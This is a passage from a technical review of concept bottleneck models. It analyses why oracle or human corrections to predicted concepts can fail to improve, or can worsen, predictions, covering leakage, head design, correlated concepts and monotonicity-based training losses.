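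The effect of the penalty on corrections might also differ after longer training. The main CUB experiments trained the soft joint model for 100 passes through the data. With 1,000 passes, the unpenalised model's accuracy before correction rose from 70.8% to 79.5%, and the penalised versions reached 80.6% and 81.0%, so the models in the main comparison were far from fully trained.

### When the concepts cannot determine the label

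When a concept set is incomplete, correcting every concept can remove information that no head could recover from the true concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small images of clothing and accessories in ten classes. Their eight concepts are categories such as "clothes", "shoes" and "tops". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, and these three classes have the same concept values. A linear head trained on the true concepts reached 60% accuracy, and adding three concepts for the season raised accuracy to 100%.

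With only the eight concepts, an ordinary soft model reached 91.2% accuracy before any correction. Its accuracy fell as the oracle corrected more concepts and ended at about 60%, the level of the head trained on true concepts. The soft model's head therefore used the true values about as well as it could, and accuracy fell 31 points because information was lost when the true values replaced the soft ones. In Havasi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the true values were sufficient, but the head did not use them correctly.

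Kalampalikis and colleagues also built a soft model that limits leakage by restricting its connections. A designer draws a graph showing which concepts each class depends on, and the head can use only those links. "T-shirt", for example, depends only on "tops". In an ordinary head, the score for "T-shirt" could also depend on tiny variations in the value for "shoes". The designer can also restrict links between concepts and make the probabilities of mutually exclusive concepts add up to 1.

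They then removed these restrictions one at a time, in versions without a residual path:

| Restrictions in the model | Accuracy | Accuracy above the 60% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Links between concepts only | 90.3% | 30.3 points |
| Links between concepts, exclusive concepts sum to 1 | 67.6% | 7.6 points |
| Links from concepts to classes only | 57.3% | 0 points |
| All three | 57.1% | 0 points |

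Restricting the links to the classes was enough to keep accuracy below the limit. The researchers measure leakage as accuracy above the limit, so a score of zero does not prove that the concepts leak nothing. A model could still use leaked information to offset wrong concept predictions without reaching 60%.

The size of a gain can also mislead. The fully restricted model starts at 57.1%, so full correction can add only about three points before accuracy reaches the limit. That is far better than the ordinary model's 31-point loss, but the ordinary model starts 34 points ahead and ends at about the same accuracy. If people correct very few inputs or none, the ordinary model will make far fewer mistakes.

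Adding a residual path to the restricted model removed most of this trade-off. The model's accuracy rose to 92.4%, and corrections still helped. The residual path has one extra unit per class, which can affect only that class. These units varied widely for classes such as "shirt" and "T-shirt", which the concepts could not distinguish, but were almost constant for "trouser" and "dress", which the concepts could distinguish. The units therefore seem to have mainly carried information that the concepts lacked, as Espinosa Zarlenga's idea of benign leakage requires.

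At each step, training switched off the whole residual path with some probability, which forced the head to classify from the concepts alone. On the version of the dataset with all eleven concepts, raising that probability made the head rely more on the concepts and made accuracy rise faster under correction. This is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated models because the model's design stayed the same, but it concerns information in the residual path, not leakage in the concept values.

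Comparisons with other models were less evenly matched. For the restricted model, the oracle chose from only the six of eight concepts that link directly to a class. For the ordinary model it chose from all eight, so some of that model's corrections may have been less useful. On CUB, accuracy also fell at some points for the ordinary soft model and for a stochastic model with hard concepts, so passing only 0s and 1s to the head does not guarantee that every correction helps.

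### Comparisons based on other scores

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) applied Parisini and colleagues' leakage score to five kinds of model trained with concept labels. Soft models leaked more than hard ones, but the hard ones often had lower task accuracy and were difficult to train. The benchmark also scores how well each concept matches the right part of the image and how distinct the concepts are. These scores may help to explain why corrections fail, but they do not measure how much accuracy a correction adds. Almudévar and colleagues expect corrections to be more reliable in hard models, because rounding discards extra information just before the head can use it.

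*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) links corrections to an "integrity" score, which is high when the internal features assigned to a concept match its meaning and contain most of the evidence for it. Models with higher scores gained more when an oracle entered true concept values and lost more when it entered false ones. The larger loss suggests that the head uses its concepts, since a head that ignored them would hardly react to false values. It also counts against the explanation that the high-scoring model simply had a larger concept layer. The paper describes this as a measure of responsiveness and warns against treating it as a direct causal measurement of leakage.

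### What a clean test would hold fixed

A clean test would compare models that differ only in how much information their concepts leak. The models would share a concept list, encoder design, head design and amount of training. An oracle would correct the same concepts in each model, in the same order and with the same values. The heads would also need to be trained on true concept values to the same extent, a condition that most of the comparisons above don't meet.

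An adjustable leakage penalty is one way to do this. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) turn Parisini and colleagues' score into a training penalty for models that classify news articles from text and images. They square the difference between the information that the predicted and true concepts carry about the label, so a unit is also penalized for carrying too little. Researchers could train copies of one model with different penalty weights and correct them all in the same way. They would have to leave the head unchanged, because Moreau and colleagues' full method also replaces the linear head with a more flexible one, and Koh and colleagues' x-ray results suggest that this alone can change the effect of corrections.

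Another way is to remove the leaked information from a trained encoder's outputs without changing their range. For each concept, researchers could take all the inputs for which the encoder predicts "present" and randomly shuffle their values, then do the same for "absent". In the cat and dog example, every animal would still have a fur value of 0.95 or 0.85, but the value would no longer depend on the species. Researchers could then train one head on the original values and an identical one on the shuffled values. Each value would appear equally often in both training sets, so a correction to 1 would be equally unfamiliar to both heads, but only the first head could learn from the leak. The method is imperfect because the encoder's wrong predictions could still contain clues about the label.

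Researchers could then train two more heads, one on each set of values, with true concept values mixed in. If misreading causes most of the harm, this training should remove most of the difference between the original and shuffled versions. If information loss causes it, the difference should remain, because training can't help a head recover information that a correction has erased. Running the test on a complete and an incomplete concept set would show when each explanation applies. Starting accuracy would still differ because leaked information raises it, so researchers would need to report accuracy before and after the corrections.

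## Telling leakage apart from other causes of failed corrections

Researchers often attribute failed corrections to leakage, and Parisini and colleagues state this view most strongly. They treat poor accuracy after corrections as a test for leakage with poor sensitivity but perfect specificity. The test misses some leakage because some models, such as concept embedding models, can leak heavily and still accept corrections. Perfect specificity means that the test never gives a false alarm, so if corrections fail, the model must leak.

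Some results fit this claim. On the AwA2 animal photographs, all the models that Almudévar and colleagues tested retained little irrelevant information and responded almost identically to corrections.

A correction can fail even when nothing leaks. Suppose that 4% of patients have a sign that alone determines the diagnosis. The encoder always gives the sign a logit of +3 when it is present and −3 when it is absent. The logit carries only the concept, and the head diagnoses every patient correctly. When a doctor confirms that the sign is present, the usual rule replaces its logit with the 95th percentile of the training logits. But 96% of those logits are −3, so the 95th percentile is also −3, the value for "absent". With this correction, the model misses every patient who has the disease. CUB narrowly avoids this extreme case because Koh and colleagues dropped attributes found in fewer than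 ten of the 200 species.

Corrections can also have no effect in a model without leakage. Suppose narrowed joint space determines the label, but the encoder cannot detect it and always outputs 0.5. The encoder predicts bone spurs perfectly, and in 80% of knees the two signs are either both present or both absent. A head trained on these predictions learns to use bone spurs and ignore joint space. It is right 80% of the time, both before and after a person supplies the true values of both signs. A head trained on the true values would reach 100%, so the shortfall by Parisini and colleagues' measure is 20 points.

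Their measure cannot detect the difference because accuracy after a full correction depends only on the head and the numbers entered, not on the encoder's output. This is less of a problem in their experiments, which deliberately used encoders that could learn the concepts well. Leakage is therefore a more likely cause of failure there than in models generally.

### The number entered for a logit

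The percentile rule may also have interfered with corrections in real models, as Koh and colleagues suspected of their joint CUB model. Their version with soft concepts did not use the rule and responded better to corrections, but it may also have leaked less, which could explain the improvement.

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that the rule can also move a value in the wrong direction. Suppose the 95th percentile for "black wings" is 4 and the encoder outputs 6 for a crow. A person who confirms the black wings lowers the value to 4. By definition, about one training photograph in twenty has a logit above the 95th percentile. If one bird in ten has the attribute, those photographs could include half of the birds that have it.

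The value entered in a correction also matters in clinical data. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies concept models to acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. Entering median values fixed more wrong diagnoses than entering means.

To test whether corrections fail because of the number entered, researchers could take one trained logit model and change only that number. If corrections work with one number and fail with another, leakage alone cannot explain the failure, because the encoder leaks equally in both cases.

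### A head that is too simple

A linear head made corrections less helpful in Koh and colleagues' x-ray models. Leakage is a poor explanation, because the effect also appeared in the independent model, whose head never learns from leaked values.

A linear head adds up a separate contribution from each concept. If the label is 1 only when exactly one of two concepts is present, no linear head can classify all four combinations correctly, so at least one stays wrong even after a person corrects both concepts. Koh and colleagues did not test whether arthritis grades depend on combinations of this kind. They suggest that similar average concept accuracy might hide differences between individual concepts.

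An overly simple head also encourages leakage, so the two causes often occur together. Parisini and colleagues added such combinations to the label of their 3dshapes dataset. A linear head trained on the true concepts reached 85.9%, but a soft model with a linear head reached 99.8%, presumably because its encoder had put the combinations into the concept values. Correcting every concept in that model should lower that figure by about 14 points, even if its head uses the true values as well as a linear head can. An ordinary intervention curve includes this drop, but their shortfall score leaves it out because it compares the model with a new head of the same form.

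### Related concepts left at their predicted values

In the basic design, a correction changes one concept and leaves related mistakes in place. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, showed how such mistakes can arise. They trained an encoder on generated images of 3D shapes in which a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a many-sided ball) always appeared together or not at all, then tested it on images where the two varied independently. It recognised the torus with 99.5% accuracy but the icosphere with only 43.1%, apparently because it had learned to look for the torus when predicting either shape. On CUB, an encoder still gave confident predictions about a bird's bill after the researchers had erased the bill from the photograph.

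If an encoder like this gets the torus wrong, it will probably get the icosphere wrong too, and correcting one leaves the other wrong. This is an inference, since Heidemann and colleagues did not test a head or corrections. The icosphere unit also leaks by the definition used here, because it carries information about the torus. But the cause is the correlation in the training images, so keeping the label away from the encoder would not help. Giving more weight to images with only one of the two shapes did help, raising accuracy on the icosphere from 93.4% to 97.0% at a correlation of 0.88.

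In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that their ordinary CUB model needed 13 corrections per photograph to rise from about 68% to 90% accuracy. They then added a small network that updates the remaining concepts after each correction, and trained it on simulated corrections while keeping the encoder and head fixed. With this network, the sequential model reached 93.9%, its accuracy with every concept corrected, after about 16 corrections instead of 24.

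Their sequential and independent models had the same encoder, so two remedies can be compared. The table shows the change in the area under the intervention curve relative to the ordinary sequential model.

| Change to the sequential model | CUB | CelebA | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the head on true concepts | +7.8% | −0.2% | +0.5% |
| Update the uncorrected concepts | +2.0% | +1.3% | +0.4% |

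On CUB, the head's training mattered almost four times as much as the uncorrected concepts. On CelebA only the uncorrected concepts mattered, and on AwA2 the two effects were about equal. Updating the uncorrected concepts also increased the independent model's area on CUB by 0.9%, although its head had never learned to use leaked values.

Models with hard concepts also benefit from updating the other concepts after a correction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues' stochastic model does this with a joint Gaussian distribution, and its accuracy rose faster under correction than an ordinary hard model's. Park's model instead estimates the probability that an image belongs to each of several latent classes, which are typical combinations of concepts learned without labels. After a correction, it multiplies each class's probability by the probability of the corrected value in that class, then rescales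 the results to sum to 1.

For example, suppose an image is equally likely to belong to either of two classes. In the "mostly black" class, black wings and a black belly each have a probability of 0.9, and in the other class each has a probability of 0.1. The probability of a black belly starts at 0.5. Confirming black wings raises the probability of the "mostly black" class to 0.9, which raises the probability of a black belly to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

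Park compared the three hard models on CUB, where they all started between 67% and 73% accuracy. After five corrections, the ordinary model had reached 76.8%, the stochastic model 87.5% and the latent-class model 96.9%. Some of the latent-class model's lead may come from Park training its head partly on true concepts. In a second experiment, Park changed only how a concept embedding model calculates concept probabilities, leaving the design of its vectors and head unchanged. Average accuracy over the intervention curve rose from 87.5% to 99.3% on CUB. The vectors could still leak, so uncorrected concepts had been limiting the original model's accuracy.

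Updating the other concepts can also reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, the stochastic model's accuracy fell after the first few corrections, although its head receives only 0s and 1s. Park attributes the drop to corrections of very uncertain concepts, which move those concepts' logits a long way and can push related concepts in the wrong direction. If so, leaked decimals did not cause the drop.

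Correlation between concepts can make corrections more useful. In experiments with images of digits, *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) found that corrections to concept embedding models worked better as the correlation increased. A model that has learned how two concepts are related can benefit more from each correction.

Uncorrected concepts probably matter most early in the curve, when many remain, and leakage may matter more later. When Almudévar and colleagues strengthened their penalty on leaked information, the gains from a small or moderate number of corrections hardly changed, but the gains from a large number increased.

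### The choice and order of concepts

A curve can also rise slowly because the corrections are irrelevant. Koh and colleagues note that many of their randomly ordered corrections on CUB were probably irrelevant to the bird shown. A common alternative is to correct the most uncertain concept first, the one whose probability is closest to 0.5. Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared this order with a random one in the same trained models and found a large gap, which could not come from leakage because the models were the same.

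*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compared several such rules on CUB. Correcting single concepts generally worked better than correcting whole groups, except when the order was random. One possible reason is that a group includes concepts the model already had right. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, report that in the same work, correcting only some sets of concepts easily fixed a wrong prediction.

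The order in which concepts are corrected can explain why accuracy rises slowly or dips temporarily, but not why it is low once every concept has its true value. By then, an ordinary model's head receives the same input regardless of the order.

### People who are mistaken or unsure

Oracle experiments leave out human error. On CUB, even an accurate observer can do worse than the oracle, because the head learned from one shared list of concept values per species. Someone who correctly describes a dull-coloured female bird may enter values that conflict with that list.

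The experiments in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* showed that mistakes do more harm in a model that responds strongly to its concepts. If, for example, a true value raises accuracy by 2 points on average and a false one lowers it by 6, a person has to be right more than three quarters of the time for the changes to help overall. A model that updates related concepts could also spread a mistake to them, although Park reports that the latent-class model handled user mistakes better.

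*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* records how unsure people can be about concepts, and this doubt creates a different problem. In a soft model, a person who is 70% sure that a concept is present could enter 0.7. But if the head has learned to use small differences between concept values as clues to the label, it may use 0.7 as one of those clues rather than as a measure of the person's doubt. Vandenhirtz and colleagues leave the handling of unsure users to future work.

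Corrections can also help less than expected when the head has learned only from true concepts. In Bogani and colleagues' user study, which used such a head, the benefit depended partly on whether people used the controls at all.

### Three checks

Interventions can do harm through information loss or misreading, and this distinction suggests three ways to narrow down the cause. A few published experiments come close to one of them, but otherwise the interpretation of their results is based on reasoning.

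One test is to have an oracle set only the concepts that the model predicted correctly to exactly 0 or 1, leaving its mistakes unchanged. This repairs nothing, so any change in accuracy comes from losing any extra information in the original values or from the replacement values themselves. Parisini and colleagues' comparison of two 3dshapes models comes close to this test. Neither model had wrong concepts to repair, yet correcting all the concepts badly harmed one of them.

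A fall in accuracy can also occur without leakage, if the corrected value is unlike those the head was trained on. Repeating the check with each unit's average value for "present" or "absent" helps to separate the two causes. In the cat and dog example, setting fur to its average avoids the errors that a value of 1 causes, so those errors came from the unfamiliar value. Setting both fur and tail to their averages still leaves the head unable to distinguish the animals, because this removes the leaked information. In the rare sign example, the average for "present" is +3, and using it removes the failure.

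The model may still leak even if accuracy does not fall, because this check does not test for information in a residual path, in concept vectors that remain after a correction, or in the encoder's pattern of mistakes.

**Round the predictions without a person.** Every predicted concept becomes 0 or 1, whichever is closer, and the same head runs again. If R_round is the average loss after rounding, the harm from a full correction splits into two parts:

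harm = [R_round − R(∅)] + [R(all) − R_round].

The first bracket measures how much rounding the concept values worsens the prediction, and the second measures the effect of correcting wrong concepts. In the cat and dog example, the first is 0.566 and the second is zero, because no concept was wrong. In a logit model, rounding also requires choosing numbers to represent "present" and "absent", and a poor choice can distort the result.

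A fall in accuracy after rounding the concept probabilities to 0 or 1 shows that the head used their fractional values, but those values may only reflect the encoder's uncertainty. Suppose three concepts always occur together and determine the label, and the encoder gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95. A head that averages the three gets 0.62 and correctly predicts "present". Rounding them to 0, 0 and 1 lowers the average to 0.33 and makes the prediction wrong. Nothing has leaked, since the true concepts already determine the label, and correcting all three restores the right answer.

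If rounding the predicted concept values does not reduce accuracy but correcting all of them does, the decimals are not the cause. The head may have learned to use the encoder's mistakes as clues, or the dataset's concept labels may be wrong.

Researchers **refit the head on true concept values**, keeping its form the same, and compare its accuracy with the old head's when every concept is corrected. If the new head restores accuracy, the concepts contained enough information and the old head used them incorrectly. If accuracy stays low, they can try a more flexible head. If that restores accuracy, the original form was too simple, while another failure suggests that the concept set is incomplete.

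Parisini and colleagues recommend fitting heads to the true concepts before building a concept model, starting with a linear head. They warn that without this step, an incomplete concept set and an overly simple head look alike, since both lower accuracy and raise leakage scores.

On CelebA, Singhi and colleagues' sequential model stayed below 38% accuracy even with every concept corrected, and training the head on true concepts did not improve its response to corrections. The concepts probably contain too little information about the label, as Singhi and colleagues also suspect. On CUB, their sequential model reached 93.9% with every concept corrected, whereas Kalampalikis and colleagues' linear head, trained on the true values, classified every bird correctly. Most of the sequential model's remaining six points of error probably come from its head misreading the corrected values.

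Accuracy would also recover in the joint-space example, where nothing leaked, so a recovery does not show what caused the old head to misread the concepts. To find out whether leakage was responsible, researchers would have to remove the leaked information and train the head again.

The table shows the result to expect when one cause dominates. The first check uses average values.

| Main cause | Confirm right concepts | Round predictions | Correct everything and refit the head |
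|---|---|---|---|
| Head uses leaked values, complete concepts | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy returns |
| Head uses leaked values, incomplete concepts | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays low |
| Poor number for a logit | Little change | Accuracy falls if rounding uses the same number | Accuracy returns |
| Head too simple | Little change | Little change | Only a more flexible head helps |
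| Uncorrected concepts, poor order or human error | Little change | Little change | Accuracy is high even with the old head |

The causes in the last row need other comparisons. Testing the same model with corrections from an oracle and from real users would reveal human error, and changing the order of corrections would show whether the original order was poor. Updating the uncorrected concepts after each correction, as Singhi and colleagues did, would show how much their old values were limiting the gain.

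## Correcting only some of the concepts

When people correct a concept model, they tend to change only two or three concepts. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each, with help from a model that used 22 concepts. Only seven changed any concepts. They did so on 32 of the 120 images, changing an average of 2.5 concepts each time. In a second study, people played blackjack with advice from a model. Of the 52 players who could change its concepts, 23 did, changing about 2.4 at a time.

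These changes mostly made the concept values more accurate, but they mostly did not improve the model's label accuracy. Leakage may not be the reason. Furby and colleagues did not measure it, and nearly half of the specialists' 93 changes adjusted intermediate values or changed the same concept repeatedly, rather than clearly correcting an error. But these users made so few changes per image that they never came near the state L_int trains the model for, in which every concept has its true value.

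A model can be right with no corrections, right with all of them, and wrong in between. Take the earlier cat and dog model with a residual unit *z*, which is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the head

P(cat) = σ(20 × (fur − tail) + 2*z*).

Suppose a blurred photograph of a dog makes the encoder miss both the fur and the tail, so that it outputs (0.1, 0.2).

| Concepts set to 1 | Head's score | P(cat) | Label |
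|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 − 2 = −4 | 0.02 | Dog |
| Fur | 16 − 2 = 14 | above 0.99 | Cat |
| Fur and tail | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0.12 | Dog |

The encoder's two mistakes nearly cancel in the difference between fur and tail, but correcting only one of them removes that cancellation. L_int measures the loss only in the last row, so it doesn't directly penalize errors in the middle row. Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that training will keep each concept in its own slot has the same gap, because it is based on a loss that corrects a single concept, while L_int corrects all of them together.

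Verghese and colleagues study this gap. They prove that an accurate correction can do harm even when leakage nearly meets the conditions for being benign. They also measure how often partial corrections do harm and propose a training loss to prevent it.

### A residual unit that only the encoder's mistake can decode

The proof uses a model with one named concept. The true concept *C* and a missing factor *U* are independent fair coins, each 0 or 1, and the label is the number *Y* = *C* + *bU*. The encoder's predicted concept Ĉ is wrong with probability *p*. A single residual unit stores

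*Z* = Ĉ XOR *U*,

where XOR gives 1 if two values differ and 0 if they are the same.

Let *p* = 0.1 and *b* = 3, so the label is 0, 1, 3 or 4. The head computes

*f*(*c*, *z*) = *c* + 3 × (*c* XOR *z*).

Before any correction, Ĉ XOR *Z* equals *U*, because applying XOR with the same value twice cancels out. The head therefore recovers the missing factor. Its output, Ĉ + 3*U*, is off by 1 when the predicted concept is wrong and exact otherwise, so the mean squared error is 0.1 × 1² = 0.1.

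A correction replaces Ĉ with *C* and leaves *Z* as it was. If the encoder was right, nothing changes. These are the four cases in which it was wrong:

| True concept *C* | Missing factor *U* | Label | Predicted concept | Residual unit *Z* | Output before correction | Output after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
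| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In every row, the correction turns an error of 1 into an error of 3. The mean squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × 3² = 0.9, so the intervention harm is 0.8.

The residual unit *Z* encodes *U* using the predicted concept, including any mistake in it, so the head needs that same prediction to recover *U*. *Z* alone reveals nothing about *U*, because it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever *U* is. When a person replaces a wrong prediction with the true concept, the head decodes *Z* using a different concept value from the one that encoded it, and gets the opposite value of *U*.

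Refitting the head repairs little of this harm. A new head would receive the exact value of *C*, but *C* XOR *Z* matches *U* only 90% of the time. Its best estimate of *U* is therefore 0.9 or 0.1, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.09 in *U* and 9 × 0.09 = 0.81 in the label. Before the correction, the best possible head would have had an error of 0.09. If we split the harm as before, but use squared error instead of log loss, the information loss is 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72 and the misreading is only 0.08. Most of the harm is lost information, even though the correction doesn't change the residual path.

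If the residual unit stores *U* alone, the harm disappears. A head that computes *c* + 3*z* has the same error of 0.1 before the correction and no error after it. Ordinary joint training doesn't favor this version, because the two models have the same task loss and concept loss until someone makes a correction. But with the concept corrected, L_int is 0 for the plain residual unit and at least 0.81 for the coded one.

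Another option is to let the correction change the residual unit too, as Marcou and colleagues do. Here *Z* would have to flip whenever the concept flips. Their model could learn this in principle, because the covariance between a concept and a residual unit can vary between inputs, and it would need to be positive when *U* is 0 and negative when *U* is 1. However, their intervention curves average over random choices of concepts, so they could hide harm from particular partial corrections. Updating other units also slightly lowered the model's average AUC for the concepts during the first few corrections on the AwA2 animal photographs, though it recovered as the corrections continued.

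### How much the theorem proves

Verghese and colleagues state that, for any amount of harm and any tolerance, there is a model of this kind that a true correction harms by more than that amount, even though the model satisfies localisation exactly and sufficiency to within that tolerance. Localisation means that the slot adds as much information about the label as the true concept would, and sufficiency means that the residual path holds what the true concepts lack.

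Sufficiency never holds exactly in these models. It requires one bit from the residual unit, and the shortfall equals the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. This is 0.47 bits when *p* = 0.1, so the worked example is far from sufficient. Lowering *p* to 0.001 reduces the shortfall to about 0.01 bits, but the harm equals (*b*² − 1)*p*, so *b* must then be about 28 to keep the harm at 0.8.

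The harm becomes "arbitrarily large" because the scale of the label also grows without limit. The variance of the label is (1 + *b*²)/4, so the harm is always less than 4*p* times that variance. It is 32% of the variance in the worked example and 0.4% in the version with *p* = 0.001. Relative to the variance, the harm in this construction shrinks toward zero as sufficiency improves. The model also gets the same 10% of labels wrong before and after the correction, though its errors are larger afterward.

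The theorem also refutes a stronger claim than Espinosa Zarlenga's paper made, since the paper never presented benign leakage as a guarantee. In the earlier example with fur, tail and *z*, the head ignored the residual unit, so a new head would solve the problem. In the XOR model, the fault lies in what the encoder stores, and no new head can repair most of it.

The example also shows a weakness in localisation that the paper does not discuss. Localisation compares only amounts of information, not what the information is about. In the XOR model, once *Z* is known, the concept's slot adds one bit about the label, exactly as much as the true concept would. But the slot then reveals the missing factor *U* with certainty, while still predicting *C* unreliably. In the harmless model, whose residual unit stores *U* alone, the slot adds only 0.53 bits because the encoder sometimes gets the concept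 wrong. The harmless model is therefore exactly sufficient but misses localisation by 0.47 bits, while the XOR model is exactly localised but misses sufficiency by the same amount, so adding the two gaps would rate the models as equally good.

Because the proof has only one named concept, it demonstrates endpoint harm, where every concept has been corrected. Verghese and colleagues argue that the same mechanism can operate at any step of a longer series of corrections, but their evidence for partial harm comes from experiments. Those experiments use linear heads, which cannot compute XOR, so the harm must have a simpler cause. One possibility is that the residual path compensates for errors in the predicted concepts. Suppose the encoder predicts 0.6 for a concept whose true value is 1, the residual path supplies the missing 0.4, and the head adds the two. Correcting the concept to 1 raises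 the total to 1.4, so the head overshoots. This fits the explanation the researchers favour, which is that the head learns how predicted concepts and residual units vary together, including the errors, and a correction creates a combination that did not occur in training.

### Penalising each correction that raises the loss

To make partial corrections safe, Verghese and colleagues ask for monotonicity, meaning that correcting one more concept should never increase the average task loss. If this holds for every set of corrected concepts and every next concept, then correcting some or all of the concepts, in any order, can't leave the average loss higher than it was with no corrections.

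Their loss, L_mono, penalises violations. Write ℓ(*S*) for the task loss on one example after correcting the concepts in *S*. For a further concept *i*, the penalty is

max(0, ℓ(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − ℓ(*S*)),

averaged over examples and over choices of *S* and *i*. It is zero when the extra correction leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. In the XOR model, correcting the concept raises the squared error from 1 to 9 on one input in ten, so L_mono is 0.8.

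Taking the maximum before averaging makes the penalty stricter than the definition of intervention harm. If a correction lowers the loss by 0.5 on one image and raises it by 0.2 on another, the average harm is −0.15, so the definition counts the correction as safe. L_mono is still 0.1, because the decrease on one image cannot offset the increase on the other.

Training with L_mono alone could produce a useless model. A head that ignores the named concepts and uses only the residual path has a penalty of zero, since corrections never change its output. A model could also reduce the penalty by doing worse before a correction, which leaves less room for the loss to rise. L_int discourages the first shortcut whenever the true concepts contain information about the label that the residual path lacks, and the ordinary task loss discourages the second. Verghese and colleagues therefore train with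 L_mono, L_int, the task loss and the concept loss.

With 50 concepts, there are about 28,000 trillion ways to choose a set of already corrected concepts and one more to correct, so training has to sample them. For each batch of examples, the procedure samples five of these combinations. It picks how many concepts are already corrected, with every number from 0 to 49 equally likely, then shuffles the concepts to decide which ones. In a separate test with five concepts, sampling more than five combinations per batch added little benefit.

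L_mono also treats the predicted concepts as constants, so its gradient adjusts only the residual path and the head. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by distorting the concept predictions. In the synthetic experiments, concept errors rose significantly without this safeguard and rose less with it.

Earlier methods also trained models on partial corrections, but they rewarded low loss or average improvement and did not penalise each correction that raised the loss. RandInt, with a correction probability of 0.25, would correct between 5 and 20 of 50 concepts in about 99% of examples, so its training would seldom cover the first two or three corrections that a real user makes. Another method, by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, simulates whole sequences of corrections but scores the label only at the start and end of each sequence, so the loss can rise and fall in between.

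Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, came closer to a general measure. They define intervenability as the average fall in task loss over the corrections that a chosen strategy makes, such as correcting random sets of concepts. When the strategy enters true values, this is the average of −η(*S*). They used it to fine-tune ordinary networks that had no concept layer. A small added model, the probe, is trained to predict concepts from the network's internal activations. To make a correction, the method searches for activations close to the original ones from which the probe predicts the corrected values. On chest x-rays, the fine-tuned networks responded better to corrections than concept bottleneck models did. But because intervenability is an average, it can be positive even when many corrections make the model worse. If half of the sets lower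 the loss by 0.3 and the other half raise it by 0.1, intervenability is 0.1.

### Ten thousand small models

Verghese and colleagues first tested the two losses on synthetic data, where they could check every possible correction. Each input was a noisy mixture of 5 known concepts and 2 to 15 unknown ones, all continuous. The label was 1 if a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise was above zero. They varied a parameter ω from 0.1 to 0.9 to shift weight from the known concepts to the unknown ones. The models had 5 concept units, 5 residual units and a linear head.

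The researchers trained 10,500 of these models, varying the weights on L_int and L_mono, the number of unknown concepts and the correlations between concepts. With five concepts, there are only 32 sets of corrections and 120 orders, so the researchers evaluated all of them. An order counts as harmful if the average loss at some point is higher than it was before any correction.

Without either loss, 84% of the orders were harmful, and both endpoint harm and the largest partial harm were positive. L_int made endpoint harm negative, so a full correction helped, but some partial corrections still did harm. Adding L_mono cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. L_mono alone was less effective at reducing endpoint harm.

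The statistical analysis also shows the two losses reducing different harms. When the weight on L_int increased by one standard deviation, endpoint harm fell by 0.38 standard deviations. The same increase in the weight on L_mono reduced the largest partial harm by 0.34 standard deviations. At moderate weights, task accuracy stayed within 0.043 percentage points of that of a model trained with neither loss.

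### Eighty sets of bird concepts

In the second study, Verghese and colleagues used CUB's original annotations of each photograph, with all 312 attributes, instead of the usual single list of concept values for each species. From these attributes they built 80 sets of 50 concepts. A fixed, pretrained image network called CLIP turned each photograph into 512 numbers, from which linear layers computed the 50 concepts and 32 residual units. A linear head then predicted the species.

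For each set they trained three models from the same starting weights: one with neither loss, one with L_int, and one with both. An oracle corrected each model's concepts in the same 512 random orders, because fifty concepts have too many possible orders to check them all.

L_int removed the average endpoint harm, which fell from 0.0198 to −0.0019. But 91.2% of the sampled correction orders still passed through at least one harmful state before reaching the full correction. Adding L_mono reduced both the number of harmful orders and the size of the harm.

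| Average over the 80 concept sets | L_int only | L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with a harmful partial correction | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest partial harm found | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Task accuracy before correction | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Mean squared error of the concepts | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

The model with neither loss had a task accuracy of 77.94% and a concept error of 0.1410. Neither loss reduced task accuracy, but both versions predicted the concepts somewhat less accurately than this model did.

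Harm was common in this experiment but very small. A harm of 0.0054 is equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct species from 0.500 to 0.497 on every photograph. With L_mono, the largest partial harm is equivalent to a fall from 0.5000 to 0.4998. More than half of the orders still count as harmful because the threshold is a rise in average loss of 0.00000001, which could easily be due to chance in a test set of 2,374 photographs.

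The share of harmful orders also depends on how many states each order passes through. An order of 50 corrections has 49 partial states, and it counts as harmful if any one of them is harmful. Neighbouring states differ by only one concept, so they are not independent, but if they were, a 5% chance of harm in each would make about 92% of orders harmful. This calculation shows how a high share of orders can be harmful even when most partial corrections are safe.

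Small averages do not rule out serious harm to individual predictions. An average of 0.0054 could mean that 99 photographs in 100 are unaffected and that the probability of the correct species falls from 0.50 to 0.29 on the other one. The largest harm in the table is also only the largest found in the 512 orders. Those orders cover at most about 25,000 of the more than a thousand trillion partial states, so some of the remaining states probably show greater harm.

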